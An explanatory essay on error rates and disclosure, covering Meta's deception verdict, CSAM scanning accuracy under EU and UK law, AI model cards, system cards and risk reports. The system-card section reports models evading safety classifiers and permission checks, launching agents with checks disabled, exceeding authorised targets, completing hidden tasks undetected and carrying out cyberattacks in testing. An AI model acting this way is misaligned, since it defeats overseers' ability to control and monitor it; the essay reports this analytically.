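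In September Meta asked a court to dismiss another such suit, arguing that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of preventing users from ever seeing misleading content (filing quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)). This may succeed as a reading of the contract, but it doesn't fully explain why the scams got through. The impossibility of catching every fraudster doesn't explain why Meta would leave one in place when it is 94% certain. Users in an appeal before the 9th Circuit argued that Meta "has the capacity" to keep scammers off the platform, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026).

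Meta fared much worse in New Mexico, where the state sued over what the company had told the public. In September a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Facebook and its executives were wilfully deceptive (Hendrix, 2026, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*). On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. He found that Facebook had kept making promises after its own employees warned that it couldn't keep them (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Meta called the case an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" and said it would win on appeal (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

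Much of the case concerned privacy, and reporters disagree about how far the verdict covers moderation. Hendrix writes that the jury found Facebook had misled people about its policies on hate speech, violence and misinformation. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, writes that the state failed to prove that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content. Both accounts may be right if the three statements the jury did not condemn were about removing harmful content.

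Schuettler also reports that Facebook argued at the trial that it removes 99% of the content that violates its standards, but she doesn't say how the company arrived at that number. It is far above the 3% to 5% that employees estimated for hate speech in 2021, but close to the proactive rates Facebook had published for years. If it was a proactive rate, the jury heard the same misleading 99% that senators could have taken from Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony, but without his qualifier "that we take down".

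## Scanning for child abuse material: accuracy claims and billions of messages

Meta also scans private messages for images of child sexual abuse, as do Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and the social app Yubo, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). They do so under an EU law that permits scanning but doesn't require it. Since 2022 the EU's institutions have argued over whether to make scanning compulsory, leave it to the companies or restrict it to suspects. Child-protection groups say the tools are accurate enough to use on everyone's messages, but hundreds of scientists disagree. Both sides cite error rates, but often for different tools.

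### Why child-protection groups want every message checked

An official can imagine tolerating some missed spam, or even some scam ads, but would find it much harder to name a tolerable number of abused children. A message that a scanner misses may contain the only evidence that somebody is abusing a particular child. Old material matters too, because people keep sharing videos of survivors long after the abuse has ended.

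In December 2025 a coalition of children's rights advocates asked the EU to replace its temporary rules with a permanent law that lets companies search for all kinds of abuse, including grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Terre des Hommes' *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023) argues that a quick warning to a child who is being groomed can "prevent untold harm". A system that relies on complaints can't give that warning, since the child may not realise what is happening.

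The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, made the case again when the EU's legal permission for scanning was about to lapse. Its *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) warned that children would feel the consequences "from day one". The signatories saw a pause in scanning as a decision to miss abuse that companies already knew how to find.

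### Known images, new images and grooming

To find known abuse images, companies use software that reduces each picture to a short code called a perceptual hash, which is meant to stay the same when someone resizes or crops the picture. The software then compares the code with a list of codes made from images that child-protection organisations have already confirmed as abuse. It checks only whether the picture is the same as one behind the list, not what the picture shows.

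New images are not on any list of known abuse images, so detecting them requires a classifier that can distinguish abuse from a family's beach photos, and a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Detecting grooming is harder still, because it requires inferring an adult's intentions from messages that may all look innocent, such as "What time do your parents get home?", which a piano teacher might also ask.

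Supporters of scanning give very different figures for the first two tasks. Terre des Hommes puts the error rate of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's matching software, at 1 in 50 billion, and says AI tools for detecting new images have reached "99.9%". It doesn't say whether 99.9% is the share of abuse images caught, of harmless images correctly passed, or of all decisions that are right.

### Apple's calculation of one in a trillion

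Apple made the most carefully argued accuracy claim in this field in August 2021, for a plan to search the photos people upload to its iCloud storage service for known abuse images. The user's phone would compare each photo with a list of these images and attach an encrypted result. Apple's servers could count the matches and decrypt their results only if the account had more than a set number of them.

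In its *Security Threat Model Review*, Apple (2021) reports testing its image-matching hash, NeuralHash, on 100 million photos that contained no abuse material. Three falsely matched the list of known abuse images. To be cautious, Apple assumed a much higher rate in real use, one false match per million photos. It then set the number of matches needed to flag an account so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

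Requiring several matches before flagging someone makes a wrong flag far less likely. At Apple's assumed error rate, a collection of 10,000 photos would produce 0.01 false matches on average. If errors are independent, the chance of at least k false matches is about 0.01ᵏ ÷ k!, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k.

| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging an account with 10,000 photos |
|---|---|
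| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 million |
| 4 | 1 in 2.4 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 1.2 trillion |

Five matches would be enough for this account, but Apple planned to require 30 because it assumed that every customer's library was larger than any that actually existed. With a threshold of 30, the chance of wrongly flagging an account stays below one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos. Across a billion accounts, the chance of even one wrong flag would be no more than about 0.1%.

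Apple slightly overstated its caution. It called its assumed error rate of one in a million "two orders of magnitude" more conservative than the measured rate of three in 100 million, but the difference is a factor of about 33, not 100. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic pictures and found no false matches. By the 3/n rule, that gives an upper limit of about 6 in a million, so the test was too small to confirm the one-in-a-million assumption for the innocent pictures people would worry about most. This matters less because of the threshold. Even at 6 in a million, an account would need nearly a million such pictures before its risk of being wrongly flagged reached one in a trillion.

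Apple's review applies the one in a trillion figure to each account and gives no time period, but press reports misstated what it referred to. SlashGear's *Apple CSAM Detection Failsafe System Explained* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material) applied it to each photo, which would make the hash a million times more accurate than Apple had assumed. techyes' *Apple csam child abuse scanning hash system ncmec* described it as one false alert per trillion users per year.

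Apple kept its false alarm rate low by accepting misses. Someone who stored 20 known abuse images would have stayed below the threshold, and Apple would never have learned of any of them. The system would also have missed new images, however many there were. These were serious gaps to someone who wanted no child missed, and improving the one-in-a-trillion false alarm rate would not have closed them.

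### Why Apple's number did not settle the dispute

The calculation applies to false matches that happen independently of one another, but real photo libraries contain similar photos. Someone who takes 40 nearly identical pictures of a sunset has 40 photos with much the same hash, and if one falsely matches, many of the others may too.

An attacker could also cause false matches deliberately, by altering harmless pictures so that their hashes match the list and then tricking someone into saving 31 of them. The one-in-a-trillion figure doesn't cover this, but Apple had planned two safeguards. Its servers would check the flagged pictures with a second, independent hash, and its reviewers would then look at a low-resolution version of each before reporting anyone. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, notes that these versions would have to be clear enough for reviewers to recognise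 the contents. Protecting customers from false accusations therefore meant letting Apple's staff see some of their photos.

Critics also objected to what the system could be used for. In 2021 a group of cryptographers and security researchers argued that client-side scanning, which checks content on people's own devices, amounts in practice to bulk interception spread across every device. If a government managed to add a protest poster to the list of images the software looks for, the software would find people who had saved it. Every match would be correct, so the false positive rate would not measure this danger.

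Apple tried to prevent governments from using the system to search for other material. The list would include only hashes that organisations in at least two countries had submitted independently, and outside auditors could check it. If the system flagged something else, such as a poster, reviewers would not report it as child abuse. Apple also promised to refuse any request to expand the search. These are substantial protections, and a government would have had to get past several of them at once. But the last one depended on how Apple would behave under legal pressure it had not yet faced, and customers had no error rate to judge that by.

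Apple abandoned the plan before launching it. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) links to a 7 December 2022 post headed "Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning". Nobody has therefore been able to compare the one-in-a-trillion claim with results from real accounts.

### The scientists' arithmetic

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order services to scan for known and new child abuse images and for grooming, including in encrypted messages. Security and privacy researchers have published five open letters against it. More than 300 signed the first, in July 2023. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible, replied, and Troncoso and Preneel (2023) complained in *Commissioner Johansson's response to scientists' online privacy concerns goes after straw men* that she had answered claims they never made.

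The second letter, in May 2024, warned of millions of false positives a day, according to Best of AI's *EU plan to force messaging apps to scan for CSAM*. That estimate is easy to reproduce for new images but not for known ones. The table uses an assumed round number of one billion harmless images scanned a day.

| Detector | False positive rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, according to Terre des Hommes | 1 in 50 billion | 1 every 50 days |
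| NeuralHash, as Apple measured it | 3 in 100 million | 30 |
| NeuralHash, as Apple assumed for safety | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| Classifier for new images, if "99.9%" means that it wrongly flags 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| Any detector that wrongly flags 3% | 3 in 100 | 30 million |

Now suppose that another 10,000 images that day show new abuse, and that the classifier catches 99.9% of those too. It would correctly flag 9,990 images and wrongly flag roughly a million, so only about 1 flag in 100 would be right. This is the base-rate effect again, and the 99.9% figure alone doesn't show it. That figure is from 2023 and classifiers have probably improved, but one with a tenth of the false alarms would still wrongly flag 100,000 images a day.

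The same arithmetic is a much weaker argument against matching known images, because even under Apple's cautious assumption, matching produces a thousandth as many false alarms as the classifier. The IWF defends matching as effective, already in use and respectful of privacy, and it has a good case if figures like these hold up outside the laboratory.

The scientists' latest letter, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), had 594 signatories on 1 December. It says that recent research, including work on PhotoDNA, has found the widely used perceptual hashes "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". If so, the first row of the table is too optimistic. The letter also warns of deliberate false matches. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) reports the letter's warning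 that an error rate of a few percentage points would expose millions of people's data to the authorities. A few percent is plausible for software that infers intentions from a chat, but it would be an extraordinary failure for matching known images, since even 3% is a million times the rate Apple measured. On known images, the letter is more persuasive about attacks than about accidental errors.

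Missed material is a problem for supporters of scanning too. According to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*, the September 2025 letter said that small changes to an image can get it past the best detectors, and that offenders would quickly learn to make such changes if scanning became compulsory. Muffett's *it is simply not feasible to perform detection* quotes the letter's conclusion that no filter could check hundreds of millions of users "with an acceptable level of accuracy".

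The Canadian Centre for Child Protection answers such criticism in its *EU academic letter response*, saying that in more than ten years of using many of these tools it has caused the removal of millions of abuse images and videos. That is strong evidence that many people who share such material don't disguise it. It doesn't show what share of the material the tools miss, or how many harmless pictures they would flag in private messages, where abuse material is presumably much rarer than in the places a child-protection centre searches.

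### What human review can correct

Defenders of scanning often reply that a flag only starts a review. Terre des Hommes says a new EU Centre would be responsible for making sure false positives "are eliminated" before reports reach the police. The group is thus asking for zero errors of both kinds, with software that looks for every abused child and reviewers who clear every innocent person.

Reviewers could handle a million false alarms a day. At ten seconds per image, the work would take about 2,800 hours, or 350 people working eight-hour shifts, which a large technology company could afford.

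The reviewers, who would have ten seconds to judge a stranger's age, could not remove every error. If they confirmed all 9,990 real images in the example but also wrongly confirmed 1% of the million false alarms, the police would receive about 10,000 wrong reports, or about one for every correct one. For nine in ten reports to be correct, the reviewers could wrongly confirm only about 0.1% of the false alarms.

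Human review also comes too late to protect privacy, because a reviewer has to look at a picture to decide that it is innocent. The pictures most likely to fool a classifier include ones that people would least want strangers to see. The scientists compare routine scanning to "installing a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes". Apple's reviewers would have seen innocent pictures from almost nobody, because an account needed about 30 matches before anyone reviewed it. A classifier for new images that sends every flagged picture to a reviewer would expose a great many innocent ones.

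A threshold of several flags might not make such a classifier reliable enough either. In 2024 the member states' draft tried to cut false alarms by having software identify "persons of interest" before anyone acted, but the 270 signatories of that year's letter still expected many. Mistakes about new images tend to involve the same people repeatedly. A parent who often sends grandparents pictures of a toddler in the bath may trigger the classifier many times, so repeated flags are weaker evidence of guilt than repeated matches with a list of known images.

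In response to the fear that attackers could frame people or swamp the police with false matches, the Canadian Centre says that people can do the same to fire departments with false alarms. The comparison is fair on workload, since towns don't close their fire departments because of hoaxes. But a false fire alarm does little harm to the family whose house is reported, while someone the police suspect of possessing child abuse images may lose a job or access to their children before an investigator looks properly at the file. Thorn's Portnoff makes a related point about classifiers in general, that the harm from a mistake depends on whether the person affected can contest it.

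Police forces can check the whole process by measuring what share of the reports they receive concern a crime. This share is closer to real precision than a vendor's test result, but a report left out of it isn't always a software error. The software may correctly recognise a sexual picture of a 16-year-old who sent it willingly to a partner of the same age, which is not a crime in some countries. A report may also concern a real crime but contain too little information to pursue. Police counts also can't include abuse that the software missed, which is the error child-protection groups care about most.

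### Scanning everyone or only suspects

The European Parliament wants companies to scan only the messages of specific people, with a judge's prior approval. This would raise a classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are right, even if the classifier stayed the same. For example, a classifier might catch 99.9% of abuse images and wrongly flag 0.1% of other images. If 1 image in 100,000 shows abuse, about 1% of its flags are right. If 1 in 1,000 images from a group of suspects shows abuse, half of its flags are right, and if 1 in 10 does, 99% are.

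Under the Parliament's plan, nobody scans the messages of an abuser whom nobody suspects. Police often need a first clue before they can name a suspect to a judge, and scanning everyone's messages can provide one. People who reject any avoidable miss will see the plan as giving up on the children whose abusers have been careful or lucky.

The Parliament would also limit scanning to known images, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Accidental false alarms are already rare for known images, so the plan gives up the tools whose precision would gain most from targeting. But accuracy is only one of the Parliament's reasons for the plan. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, told reporters that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily, an objection that would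 apply even to a perfect detector.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's temporary permission for voluntary scanning expired on 3 April 2026, shortly after the Parliament voted by a majority of one against automated assessment of unknown private content. ntv's *EU-Parlament stimmt nun doch für umstrittene Chatkontrolle* (2026) reports that the Parliament reversed its position on 9 July, after its president had put the subject back on the agenda. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that member states adopted the new temporary law that month. The law, Regulation 2026/1881, allows voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028 and does not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

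The Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, are still negotiating the permanent law. In November 2025 the Council dropped compulsory scanning and backed making voluntary scanning permanent instead. A sixth round of talks at the end of September produced no agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). By mid-November at least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Several others wanted to leave out grooming, and some wanted known images only. France and Hungary called grooming a red line. The error rates of these options differ by a factor of a thousand or more, but the reported arguments are mostly about how much abuse each option would find.

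Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but a document leaked on 1 December put that in doubt. According to Reuter, the German Bar Association warned that Ireland, which is chairing the Council's side of the talks, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association said this could allow client-side scanning, the method Apple abandoned. Member states' ambassadors discussed the law on 2 December, and negotiators aim to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary law stays in force.

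Lawmakers have had little good evidence, though better evidence might not have produced a deal. A representative of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft pointed out that the Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning reaches no clear conclusion on whether mass scanning is proportionate.

### Defining "accurate enough" in the United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act (2023) lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material in private messages as well as public posts. To be accredited, a product must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which the government approves and publishes after taking Ofcom's advice.

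A minimum standard lets a company refuse a demand for perfection without inventing its own tolerable error rate. But a single percentage would be a poor standard. A false positive rate of 0.1% would be acceptable for sorting the files on a convicted offender's laptop, where an investigator will look at everything anyway, but it would wrongly flag a million pictures a day in the messaging example. The standard would have to limit misses and false alarms separately for known images, new images and grooming, and account for how many harmless messages the tool will scan. It would also have to include tests against people trying to fool the tool, since a tool could meet every limit on ordinary photos and still fail on deliberately altered ones.

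## Model cards and risk reports: what developers write down about error

A regulator can limit a tool's misses and false alarms only if somebody measures and records them. AI developers do much of this in model cards, which describe what a model is for, how the developer tested it and where it fails. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much longer versions, called system cards, with their leading models. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it rates the danger of a catastrophe in words such as "low". These documents describe many kinds of failure, but an executive who reads only the summaries will seldom learn how often a safeguard fails.

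### The first model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every model they release. Buyers at the time had little information to judge a model by. For example, commercial face recognition systems were already in use when researchers found that they made far more errors on darker-skinned women. A card would list the intended uses, the uses to avoid and the known limitations. It would also break the results down by group, give the reasons for the choice of threshold and include confidence intervals where possible. Online cards would ideally have a slider to show how the errors change at other thresholds.

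For classifiers, Mitchell and colleagues recommended publishing four error rates and stating which ones the developer prioritized. Their example was surveillance, where the people watching want few misses but the people being watched want few false alarms. The table applies the four rates to the invented chatbot filter described earlier, which catches 99 of 100 harmful requests and wrongly flags about 1,000 of 999,900 harmless ones.

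| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | Misses ÷ all harmful requests | 1% |
| False positive rate | False alarms ÷ all harmless requests | 0.1% |
| False discovery rate | False alarms ÷ all flagged requests | 91% |
| False omission rate | Misses ÷ all requests let through | 0.0001% |

In this example, only one request in 10,000 is harmful, so the last rate would be low even with the filter switched off. A company that published only that rate could truthfully tell its board that one in a million of the requests it let through was harmful.

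Breaking results down by group shows errors that are not visible in an average. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for software that detects smiles in photos. The software's four overall error rates were between 4% and 14%, but its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A second card compared two versions of a classifier for toxic comments, the first of which performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

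Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that standards strict enough to prevent misleading cards were unlikely in the near term.

### What audits of the cards found

In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues searched 32,111 model cards by keyword for the standard sections. The cards came from October 2022 data on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Of these cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most popular cards, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

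Many of the sections that did exist contained no error rates. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections discussed results, so about 4% of all the cards did. Among the 100 most popular cards, 89.2% of the limitations sections included disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was not for production use. These disclaimers may protect the developer, but a buyer can't learn from them how often the model fails.

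Writing a model card takes little time. One of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each, and the models' weekly downloads rose moderately afterwards. Testing a model properly takes much longer. This may explain why developers describe how they trained a model, which they have already done, more often than they describe its errors.

A smaller audit, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards. Comparing this with the earlier 15.4% doesn't show how much practice changed, because the two audits used different samples and scoring methods. In the later audit, cards still covered technical details much better than safety, and only about 60% described out-of-scope uses.

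The format is part of the problem. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original model card template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing, finds that model cards rarely report how much results vary across repeated tests with different random settings. A model may refuse a dangerous request once and answer it the next time, and a card with one result per request wouldn't show this.

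### What two system cards tell an executive

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, including a four-page summary. For GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, OpenAI published a system card, a short safety overview for general readers, and posts about the launch and the safeguards. The table lists statements from these documents that a busy executive might see.

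| Statement | What it covers | Which error it describes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in hacking jailbreak tests | OpenAI's own test requests | Misses |
| GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases | One test with difficult or impossible tasks | The model exceeding its instructions |
| GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones | Challenging requests from users and testers | Both, without rates |
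| Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch | Uses that Anthropic does not intend to block | False alarms, without a rate |
| Mythos 5.1 got around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of cases | Completions that Anthropic monitored in internal use | The model evading controls |

The first figure shows real progress. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 59% of these requests, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. But these were jailbreak tests, so 8.5% is not the failure rate in ordinary use, and OpenAI also runs classifiers that may stop a request the model would have answered. An executive could conclude that the new model resists these attacks much better than the old one, but could not calculate how many attacks will get through the whole system.

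The 0% comes from a test that OpenAI built after an incident involving Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. The fall from 48% is far too large to be chance unless the test was very small. But under the 3/n rule, 100 independent trials without a failure would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

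In the overview, OpenAI calls the change in unsafe answers and needless refusals a "Pareto improvement", an economics term for a change that makes something better and nothing worse. The claim is useful because it rules out the company having reduced one error by accepting more of the other. But it doesn't show how large either improvement was, and many executives won't know the term.

Anthropic says openly in its summary that Mythos 5.1 is worse than earlier models in some ways. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, though it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The card's contents list puts the results for harmful and harmless requests in neighbouring sections, so a reader who looks can find both. The summary gives only the direction of the change, so an executive can't tell whether "somewhat more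 often" means a rise from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 1.1%.

The company also writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of the five levels on Anthropic's draft scale, so the statement doesn't rule out jailbreaks at the second-highest level. A reader who doesn't know the scale could think that nobody has found a serious jailbreak.

The 0.01% figure, which looks the most precise, covers cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check, or started other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. If the company monitored 10 million completions (an invented number), there could have been up to 1,000 such cases. The figure includes only cases the monitoring caught. In the same summary, Anthropic reports that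 Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which it treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

None of these statements comes with a margin of error, and they can change after publication. In September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test because it had set up the original test wrongly. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card, including its description of one safeguard, two days after launch. Both companies list such changes in a log, which is good practice, but an executive who saved the first version would not know about them.

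### A clearer way to report both errors

Anthropic reported a more complete result in October, giving the detection rate and the false positive rate at the same threshold and stating what the detection rate is a share of. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each reply, whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. On Fable 5, the system flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

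If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, so only about 7% of flags would be correct. This would be intolerable if each flag blocked a reply, but Claude makes the assessment after it has replied. Each assessment includes a priority score, so human reviewers can start with the most serious cases.

The 78% leaves out any misuse the stronger classifier missed, so it is still not the share of all misuse that Anthropic catches. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is a good reason to use several methods, and it suggests that no single classifier provides a complete list of misuse to measure against.

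### How "very low" became "low"

For the rarest and worst outcomes, developers have no failure rate to report, so they describe the risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model acting on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" in February 2026 and raised it to "low" on 14 August.

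The company's summaries don't give a number for either word. The September system card describes the change as a change in the risk of "catastrophic harm", without giving a probability or a time period. An executive can learn that Anthropic is more worried than it was, but not whether "low" means one chance in 100 or one in 100,000, so readers will assume very different numbers.

The ratings summarise an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) draws its case on sabotage from experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates and tests before release. No one can check the result against a count of past AI catastrophes. A probability would therefore also be a judgment, but a range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year" would let readers compare this year's judgment with last year's, or with another company's.

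Anthropic attributes the August change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that three models had carried out cyberattacks during internal testing. Greater uncertainty can raise the estimated risk even if the most optimistic estimate stays the same. If a team sees a 90% chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000, the average risk is about 1 in 9,000. If an incident leads the team to consider both equally likely, the average rises to about 1 in 2,000. An executive who sees only a one-word risk rating can't tell whether the developer has found a new danger or lost confidence in its earlier reassurance.

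News reports gave different impressions of the same change. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) put the increase in the headline and explained below it that the company still considered the risks low. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described the category as "smaller hazards", such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, and SC Media, which used it as a source, did the same. Anthropic's card describes the category as catastrophic harm. Readers of the trade press could have thought that a minor risk had increased slightly.

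Another rating changed because a safeguard had been off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the lapse lasted eleven months, and that Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Nearly all of the 133 million unprotected exchanges may have been harmless. But a published miss rate for the classifier would not have revealed the gap, because a miss rate covers only the traffic that the classifier checks.

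Outside reviewers can check whether a developer's evidence supports its risk rating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to some unpublished material when it examined Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. An executive can use that finding to judge how far to rely on the "very low" rating, though it doesn't mean the risk was high. By August Anthropic rated this risk "low", and the security blogger thought it did so with noticeably less conviction than before, partly because models had become too capable for its best tests.

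Some wording combines the size of a risk with a decision to accept it. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. "Sufficiently" means that OpenAI considers the remaining risk acceptable. A government might find the same risk unacceptable, but it would first need an estimate of that risk.

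### How the same models score 97% and 86%

The same performance can also look very different depending on how it is measured. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The Google researchers asked each question six times and calculated the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

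The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The table also shows what the stricter score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right, and adds Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right, if independent | All 16 right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
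| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |

The measured scores are higher than they would be if errors were independent, because errors cluster on certain questions, as successful prompt injections do on certain tasks. On average across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

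A third, more flattering scoring method counts a group as correct if at least one of its 16 answers is right. All six models in the table met that standard in practically every group. Google could therefore truthfully give Gemini 4 Carbon's score as 100%, 95.6% or 80.5%. Someone who asks one question and can check the answer needs the single-try score, while a company that runs an automated task all day should care more about consistency. The stricter measure matters even more for safeguards, because an attacker can keep asking until one request gets through.

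The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores understate how well models answer ordinary simple questions. People with only pen and paper were right on 90.8% of single tries at the original question in each group. The models did better than that on single tries, but an executive who heard only their stricter score, 86%, might wrongly conclude that they were less reliable than people.

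Kelly and colleagues also report margins of error, some of which are too wide to support a ranking. Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8%, with a margin of 5.8 points either way, so the test can't establish that GPT-6.2 Sol, at 86.9%, is more consistent.

### Reasons to publish less

Developers have a security reason to withhold some error rates. If a company announced that its filter missed 2% of requests about explosives but 15% of those about one kind of toxin, attackers would know to focus on the toxin. The threshold slider that Mitchell and colleagues suggested for ordinary classifiers could also help attackers stay just below a filter's threshold.

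This argument is strong for detailed miss rates but weak for false alarm rates, which are of little use to an attacker. An overall miss rate is also much less useful to an attacker than a list of weak spots, and attackers can test public models themselves. Zhang and colleagues published their catch rate but gave only an illustrative version of the instruction that Claude receives. Developers can also let outsiders check what they withhold. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic showed the redacted passages to METR and to its own internal reviewers, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

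Lawyers also worry that a plaintiff could quote a published miss rate as proof that the company knew people would get hurt. Something similar happened outside court in the Fable 5 dispute, when an official treated Anthropic's warning about jailbreaks as evidence that it had knowingly accepted the risk. But keeping quiet doesn't remove the evidence, because employees' warnings may come out later, as they did in the New Mexico case against Meta. A company that discloses its error rates at least can't be accused of hiding them, and some laws require it to disclose accuracy anyway.

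Finally, people misread numbers. OpenAI's figures on suicidal users show how easily someone can apply the failure rate from a deliberately hard test to a million people. OpenAI removed a chart from the GPT-6 Astra card "to reduce confusion" and added examples of the behaviour it had measured. Examples may help readers understand what went wrong, but they don't show how often it happens. People misread words just as easily, as the coverage of "low" showed. A developer can prevent many misreadings by stating what it counted and whether the test was harder than ordinary use.

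The developer that publishes the most about its models' risks may still look the worst. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, on Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, and thought somewhat better of the company for it. Most customers will see only the headline about rising risks, and may prefer a rival that has published nothing comparable. A common format would reduce this disadvantage. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) introduces a tool that gathers 101,843 test results for 5,816 models into records of the same kind and shows what is missing from each, so missing information would also count against a developer.

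## Laws that require zero risk and laws that define tolerable risk

After a team publishes an error rate, someone still has to decide whether it is low enough. Lawmakers have faced the same question about food, factories and roads. In 1958 the US Congress banned every food additive found to cause cancer, however small the danger. British safety law makes employers keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. The EU's AI Act is closer to the British approach, but it sets no numerical limits and lets the company that built the system judge first whether the risk is acceptable.

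### The Delaney Clause

Under the Delaney Clause, no additive counts as safe if it induces cancer in people or animals. Congressman James Delaney proposed the ban after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. He said the decision had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked", according to the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Officials can judge whether a test was sound, but once they find that an additive causes cancer, they can't consider how small the risk is or what benefits the additive has.

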